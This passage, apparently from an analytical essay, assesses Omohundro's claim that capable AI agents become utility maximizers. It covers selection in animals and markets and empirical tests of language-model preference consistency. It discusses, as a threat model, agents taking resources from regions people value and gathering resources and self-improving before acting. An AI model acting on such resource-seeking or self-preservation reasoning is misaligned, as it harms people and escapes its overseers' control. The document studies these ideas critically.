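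The agent could instead commit to accepting only the San Francisco offer, for an average change of +1.5 in pay and −0.5 in quiet. This is better than accepting both offers on pay but worse on quiet, so Petersen's rule allows it. The rule also allows accepting only the Berkeley offer. Each of these three plans is best for some fixed weighting of pay and quiet. Accepting only the San Francisco offer, for example, is best if pay has more than three times the weight of quiet. Refusing both offers is not best under any weighting.

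In this example, an agent that avoids waste will act as if it had a utility function, even if it has never decided how much quiet it would give up for a raise. This partly restores Omohundro's conclusion, though an observer can't predict which weighting the agent's behavior will fit. The reply also assumes that each standard is already a consistent numerical scale and that the agent can commit itself before it knows which offer it will receive.

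### Choices that only look irrational

The claim about natural selection has to be tested on choices that animals make, such as which food to take. In 2014 the biologists John McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Alasdair Houston showed that an animal that gathers food at the highest possible rate can still have cyclic preferences, and that an extra option can change which of the other options it takes. This happens because the food an animal can see may indicate what will be available later, such as whether a food will soon disappear or a better one will come back.

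An invented example shows both effects. An animal has two hours to feed. Nuts provide 20 units of energy but take both hours to open. Insects provide 12 units in an hour and then disappear. Berries provide 11 units an hour and remain available.

| Foods available | What the animal takes first | Total | Total if it starts with the other food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuts and insects | Nuts | 20 | 12 |
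| Insects and berries | Insects, followed by berries | 23 | 22 |
| Berries and nuts | Berries, followed by more berries | 22 | 20 |

The animal takes nuts over insects, insects over berries, and berries over nuts, the same pattern as in the three towns. When all three foods are present, it takes insects first, although it would take nuts first if there were no berries. Yet it gets as much food as possible every time.

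The animal's choices fit a utility function, the total amount of food. They look inconsistent only to an observer who ignores what the animal eats in the second hour. The model therefore doesn't contradict expected-utility theory, but it shows that natural selection need not remove cycles from the choices we observe. Selection may even leave the animal open to exploitation. An experimenter could offer the same pairs of foods in a laboratory, where they no longer indicate anything about the next hour, and the animal would make the same kind of mistake as the bird did with the bumper.

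The model is also relevant to Allen and Wallach's complaint that Omohundro's theory allows any behavior, because redescribing the options afterward could make almost any choices look consistent.

Competition can also favor a change in the agent's goals, a point Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. Suppose a rival can steal $10 from an agent, and retaliation would cost the agent another $3 and the rival $15. After the theft, an agent that cares only about money won't retaliate, so the rival can steal safely. An agent that values retaliation for its own sake, and can prove this to the rival, will keep its $10. It still maximizes a utility function, but not the one it started with. If the threat fails, it will spend $3 on retaliation that brings in no money.

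### When markets reward accurate beliefs

Markets put more direct pressure on mistakes, because traders who bet badly lose wealth to those who bet well. In 2006 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when this process favors accurate beliefs. Their main positive result assumes that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every relevant event, and that traders are equally patient. Under these conditions, traders with accurate beliefs survive, while the share of those who are persistently wrong shrinks toward zero.

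Suppose two traders bet every day on whether 101 will jam, and the true chance is 40%. One believes it is 40% and the other believes it is 50%. Each spends the same fraction of their wealth every day and divides the rest between the two outcomes according to their beliefs. After a jam, the mistaken trader's wealth grows by a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 relative to the other's. After a clear day, it shrinks by a factor of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. The average daily change in the logarithm of this ratio is

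$$0.4\ln 1.25+0.6\ln 0.833=-0.020.$$

Relative to the accurate trader's wealth, the mistaken trader's wealth therefore typically falls by about 2% a day and halves in about five weeks.

Patience can reverse this result. If the accurate trader spends 3% of their wealth every day and the mistaken one spends only 0.5%, the mistaken trader gains about 0.5% a day on average and ends up with nearly everything. Selection can also fail in incomplete markets. If nobody offers bets on traffic, people who are wrong about it don't lose wealth to people who are right. A trader who overestimates the return on savings may even get rich by saving more than others.

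Blume and Easley's traders also maximize expected utility from the start. Their model can therefore show which beliefs survive among such traders, but not that markets turn other agents into expected-utility maximizers. An agent with cyclic preferences over the three towns might lose all its money to people who sell rides. That would reduce its influence without correcting its preferences, and new agents with the same fault could replace it. For competition to make the whole population more rational, either the losers have to learn from their losses or their replacements have to resemble the winners.

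### Taking resources from elsewhere

Omohundro's predictions about resources concern what an agent does once it pursues its goals effectively. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models one of them mathematically. The model divides a universe into regions, and actions in each region may require resources, produce them, or both. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of all the regions, and it always follows the best available strategy.

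They prove that the agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about if it can do so without a lasting loss and the resources would let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. If it cares slightly about the region, it will still interfere as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

Their example is a universe made of bits. Burning a bit destroys it and releases one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 uses one unit. Suppose region A starts as 0000 and region B as 0101, and the agent gets 1 unit of utility for each 1 in region A. If it uses only A, it has to burn two bits to change the other two, which gives it 2 units of utility. If it burns all of B, it can change every bit in A and get 4.

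An agent may destroy part of region B even if it cares about B. If each 1 in B is worth 0.7 to the agent, it will keep the two ones and burn the two zeros, for a total of 4.4. People who lived in B and valued the pattern 0101 would still lose it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this result to argue against the idea that a powerful agent would leave people alone because it had no interest in them. The agent in their model trades with others only while trading gains it more than taking would.

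The bit universe also shows why an agent might seek resources before doing anything else. An agent with no energy can't change any bits until it burns one. Similarly, an agent that is too weak to act on its goals has a reason to gather resources and improve itself until it can. Omohundro notes that a better algorithm would raise an agent's performance for its entire future, which makes early improvements especially valuable.

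This reasoning requires some ability to predict the effects of actions, which many simple agents lack. A shaper can still give them the same behavior directly. Insects avoid predators without working out that death would prevent them from feeding.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge two major limits to their model. Their agent finds the best strategy however much computation that takes, so the theorems don't predict when a real, limited system would discover it could take resources from elsewhere. The agent is also separate from the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation and self-improvement awkward to represent. The model shows what follows if an agent maximizes a utility function, but it gives no reason to expect agents to develop that way.

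### Does the design matter?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that predictions like Omohundro's assume a particular kind of AI, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a system reasons with explicit statements about the world, and a separate part manages its goals and seeks the highest expected utility. Loosemore contrasts this with a system of many small units that keep adjusting to one another to satisfy a large number of weak constraints. Its goals are distributed among these constraints, so one badly written goal would have less influence on its behavior. He observes that nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while the world's roughly seven billion people are all general intelligences of the other kind.

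Omohundro expects self-improvement to turn any initial design into a rational agent, so Loosemore's objection is only as strong as the reasons to doubt that this will happen. The dispute over completeness shows that an agent can remove every money pump and still lack a utility function, so Omohundro can't assume this will happen. Finding out how consistent current AI models' choices are requires measurement.

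Most people seek resources such as money and try to stay alive, even though few could write down a utility function. Loosemore's comparison with people is therefore no reason to think that a system with distributed goals wouldn't seek resources, but it might do so less single-mindedly than a logical system.

The early steps of Omohundro's argument are fairly strong for preference cycles and inconsistent probabilities, at least where someone exploits the fault or the repair takes few resources. The final step, to a complete utility function, needs further assumptions. But an agent can have a reason to gather resources without a complete utility function. The agent with a gap in its preferences between San Francisco and Berkeley would still rather have an extra $10 in either town, and it can go after the money without deciding where to live. Filling the gap wouldn't remove this incentive, but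 a strong preference about how it gets the money might. So might a design like Drexler's services, in which each system stops when its task is done.

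## Whether AI systems have followed the sequence

Omohundro thinks technologies progress through the same sequence of stages as organisms, though he gives no dates or examples. Computers have become faster by many orders of magnitude since the 1940s, so if more computing power produces the stages one by one, AI methods should have appeared in roughly his order.

### The order in which methods appeared

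| Date | System | Most demanding stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–49 | Grey Walter's light-seeking "tortoises" | Stimulus-response |
| 1959 | Arthur Samuel's checkers program | Deliberation, with some learning |
| 1966–72 | Shakey | Deliberation |
| Mid-1980s | Brooks's first robots | Mostly stimulus-response |
| 1989 | Russell and Wefald's Othello program | Meta-reasoning |
| 2013 | DeepMind's first Atari network | Simple learning |
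| 2016 | DeepMind's episodic agent | Episodic memory |
| 2025 | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-improvement, in part |

The first and last rows of the table fit, but the middle rows are badly out of order. Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, used a symbolic model of its surroundings to plan how to move between rooms and push blocks. Brooks's robots, which had no central model, came more than a decade later. Botti describes them as a reaction to symbolic planners, which were fragile and often couldn't replan as fast as the real world changed. Designs that combined both approaches, such as TouringMachines (1992), followed in the 1990s.

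Consumer products didn't follow the sequence either. Stores sold chess computers in the late 1970s, about two decades before spam filters that learned from their users' mail became common.

Omohundro could reply that he ranks designs by computing resources, not by date. Brooks's robots fit that ranking, since the simpler toy cars Tom and Jerry needed only 256 logic gates, while Shakey depended on a room-sized computer. But deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, doesn't fit it. The 2015 version of DeepMind's Atari system adjusted more than a million numbers over about 38 days' worth of play per game. It had no model to plan with, yet it used far more computing than Shakey's planner.

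The designers' prior knowledge explains the difference. Shakey could plan without first learning how its world worked because its engineers wrote its model by hand. The Atari network had to learn what mattered on the screen from the pixels and the score. Learning a few unknown payoffs takes little computing, as Omohundro's order assumes, but learning to interpret images can take much more than planning in a simple world that engineers have already described.

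### The parts of a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. An agent built on one runs the model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a web browser. Botti lists reasoning, memory and tool use as the main abilities of such agents. Sorting their parts by Omohundro's stages gives mixed results. The dates below are approximately when each part came into wide use.

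| Part | Date | Closest stage | How long its contents last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses stored in the network | 2020 | Stimulus-response | Until developers retrain the model |
| Learning from examples in a conversation | 2020 | Simple learning | Until the conversation ends |
| Written reasoning before an answer | 2022 | Deliberation | Usually until the task ends |
| Notes and logs outside the network | 2023 | Episodic memory | Until someone deletes them |
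| Control of thinking time | 2024 | Meta-reasoning | Set by training or by the user |

AI assistants gained external memory after written reasoning, and they still have hardly any durable learning. Suppose a commuter tells an assistant on Monday that roadworks have narrowed Freeway 101. The assistant can use this for the rest of the conversation, but its neural network doesn't change. On Tuesday it will take the roadworks into account only if it wrote a note, finds the note and uses it correctly. The bandit learner with four small counters keeps its estimates for life, so its learning is more durable, though much narrower.

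The classification also depends on what counts as the current sensation. A language model whose weights stay fixed during use only maps its input to probabilities for the next piece of text. It is a very large stimulus-response system if the whole conversation counts as one sensation, but it can learn and deliberate if the conversation counts as memory, because each step it writes becomes input to the next.

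Agents only partly control how long they think. With some models, the user chooses a level of reasoning effort, and within that level the model stops according to habits it acquired in training. This may not count as meta-reasoning under Icard's stricter definition. Current agents also do much of the work of AI research, but they do not completely redesign themselves, which Omohundro's next stage requires.

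A system can have the parts of a sophisticated agent without being rational, and tests of rationality can measure different things: task competence (how well the system does a job), consistency (whether its choices fit together), or pursuit of a stable goal (whether it keeps working toward the same outcome when circumstances change). A system can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a pocket calculator is competent and consistent but pursues no goal, and a person may spend years getting fit while still choosing lunch inconsistently.

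### Exploration in language models

Bandit problems test competence at learning. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that smaller versions of Google's Gemma 2 model tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in the conversation, even if its reward was low. The largest version, with 27 billion parameters, mostly avoided this but settled too early on the action with the best reward so far. When the researchers had this version write out an algorithm based on upper confidence bounds and calculate the values, they found a gap between working out the right action and taking it.

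*When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained on bandit problems had lower regret over 300 pulls than the original model, so they earned more, but they more often abandoned the best lever for good. The trained models chose that lever either almost always or very rarely.

Suppose one lever wins 70% of the time and the other 50%. An agent that spends 30% of 300 pulls on the worse lever loses 90 × 0.2 = 18 wins on average. An agent that settles on a lever immediately, and picks the wrong one in a fifth of its runs, loses 60 wins in those runs and none in the others, or 12 on average. The second agent loses fewer wins on average, even though it fails to find the better lever in a fifth of its runs. Theoretically optimal policies also sometimes abandon the better lever, but the trained models did so more often.

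*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) shows that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model can score well while exploring poorly. With little randomness in their output, the models chose the better of two levers 95% to 98% of the time, but they tended to start with the lever labeled X, which happened to be the better one. Choosing at random works less well than trying the lever the agent knows least about, and making Gemini's output much more random reduced its rate from 98% to 65%.

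The same experiment included two levers with equal chances of winning, and treated an uneven split between them as a bias. Such a split is weaker evidence of a fault, because an agent earns the same on average however it divides its pulls.

Reasoning may help models explore a little better. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), reasoning versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek mixed random exploration with exploration aimed at uncertain options, much as people do, but they still explored poorly when they had four levers to choose from instead of two. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

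### Do larger models choose more consistently?

The most influential evidence that AI systems follow the sequence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two events at a time and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

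They then fitted a utility to each event. Each event X has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model's chance of choosing X over Y is

$$P(X\succ Y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_X-\mu_Y}{\sqrt{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose X 79% of the time. The better these utilities predict choices left out of the fitting, the more consistent the preferences are.

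The fit improved with scale, and cycles like the one among the three towns became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model settled each pair by a coin flip. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. The best of them named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time when they answered open questions.

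This is good evidence that larger models gave more consistent answers in this format, but part of the improvement may come from competence. A weak model that misreads the options or tends to answer "A" will look indifferent or inconsistent even if it has no conflicting preferences. None of the models redesigned itself, so the result doesn't test Omohundro's claim about self-improving systems.

GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a finding that drew particular attention. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries. It favored some countries over others on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, but when they added a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison.

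Their scoring differed from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates, so this is not an exact replication. The result is still the strongest objection to the method, because a forced choice can produce a ranking where the model would otherwise give none. Models other than GPT-4o show the effect too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and also allowed them to answer that two options were equal or that it depended. They did so in 48% to 100% of questions about stated preferences, depending on the model.

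A neutral answer is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect true indifference, a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, or training that discourages ranking nationalities. Adding one life to one side, like the extra dollar in Thornley's test, would help separate these explanations.

### Improving one option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested newer models in a similar way. They rewrote 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements in seven versions each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 statements from related categories. A model that chooses the fourth version over some alternative shouldn't choose that alternative over the fifth. If it does, its choices form a cycle when it also prefers the fifth version to the fourth, which the models nearly always did when asked directly.

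The researchers plotted how often the model chose each version, with one curve for each combination of a set of versions and an alternative. They counted the curves that never fell and separately tested for a clear upward trend.

| Model | Never fell, reasoning off | Never fell, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% | 64% | 58% |
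| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% | 79% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% | 82% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% | 77% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% | 86% | 77% |

Larger models weren't always more consistent. GPT-5.4 did worse than its Mini version whether reasoning was on or off, and Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 60%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale, although turning reasoning on lowered GLM-4.5's score. They also suggest that small models may become more consistent when trained on the output of larger ones, but they didn't test this.

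The low scores sound worse than they are, because occasional small dips could produce them. If each of the six steps up a curve had an independent 8% chance of being a small dip, only 61% of curves would never fall, close to the study's average of 59.5%. A flat curve also counts as never falling. Opus 4.6 did well partly because its curves were nearly flat, and it has the lowest trend-test scores in the table. A flat curve may be reasonable if even the most desirable version of a statement matters less than the alternative, but a model that ignored the changes would also produce one. A high score in the first two columns therefore isn't enough to show that a model's values are consistent.

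Prices can also test economic rationality. Someone who would pay $30 for one mug and $20 for another should be willing to pay about $10 to trade the second for the first. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models to make such estimates on a person's behalf and found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the answers. An assistant that shops for its user could therefore make different choices depending on how it asks for the estimates. The models failed to describe someone else's preferences consistently, which doesn't show what they would choose themselves.

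Inconsistent choices may also come from several orderings that are each consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explores this possibility for the repeated choices of a single model. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

- Berkeley, San Francisco, Palo Alto
- San Francisco, Palo Alto, Berkeley
- Palo Alto, Berkeley, San Francisco

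It will choose Berkeley over San Francisco, San Francisco over Palo Alto, and Palo Alto over Berkeley, each two thirds of the time. Its more frequent choices therefore form a cycle, even though none of the rankings contains one. More reasoning would remove the cycle if it led the model to favor one ranking strongly enough. For example, if the model used the first ranking 60% of the time and the others 20% each, its more frequent choice in every pair would match the first ranking.

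### Systematic and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at consistency in mistakes rather than preferences. They separated error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes when the model repeats the task:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

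Suppose a trip takes 40 minutes and a model gives each of two estimates half the time.

| Estimates | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 and 60 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 30 and 50 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Error-incoherence, the share of total error due to variance, can rise as a model improves. If squared bias falls from 60 to 10 and variance falls from 40 to 20, total error falls from 100 to 30, but error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

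The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and a range of Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. They usually gave a model the same question or repair at least 30 times. They adapted the measure to each kind of task. For software repairs, for example, they recorded which of the project's tests each attempt passed.

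Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions usually take more reasoning, which could explain part of this. But even when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were less consistent, though about as accurate. A larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model is struggling, while a larger budget may give it more chances to correct itself.

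Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions a smaller share of their error came from variance. On the hardest questions, this share stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

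Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If the squared bias is 10 and the variance is 20, averaging four independent answers would reduce the variance to 5 and error-incoherence from 67% to 33%. An agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments give convincing evidence that results on these tasks are inconsistent, but the inference from results to goals is weaker. A coding agent that always tries to pass every test could fail different ones on each attempt, which would count as variance even though its goal never changed. A program that always answers "A" would make purely systematic errors without pursuing a goal. The researchers also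 point out that a badly specified training objective adds bias that greater capability wouldn't remove, and they chose tasks where they thought this problem was small.

### Working for a preferred outcome

If a model's preferences are goals, it should work harder when a preferred outcome depends on its success. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities for outcomes such as saving lives in particular countries or adopting particular policies. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters was almost exactly as predictable as the average, so high consistency on this test no longer seems to require a very large model.

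The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models compared pairs of entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51% |
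| Explicit appeal for effort against none | 77% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 41% |

The preferred outcomes had no reliable effect for any model on any task. Direct appeals did succeed, which shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could detect it. This is strong evidence that the outcomes a model consistently says it prefers needn't act as incentives, at least when the model can change only the quality of a short text.

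A model might still pursue an outcome in other ways, such as choosing which task to do or refusing one. It might also have learned to do its usual best for any acceptable cause, or it might treat the sponsor's promise as fiction. The writing did get worse when the outcome was harmful, so what would happen after the competition sometimes mattered. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop could reflect a learned reluctance to help such causes rather than a goal of preventing the harm. Researchers could test this by letting a model work against a harmful outcome and seeing whether it makes an extra effort.
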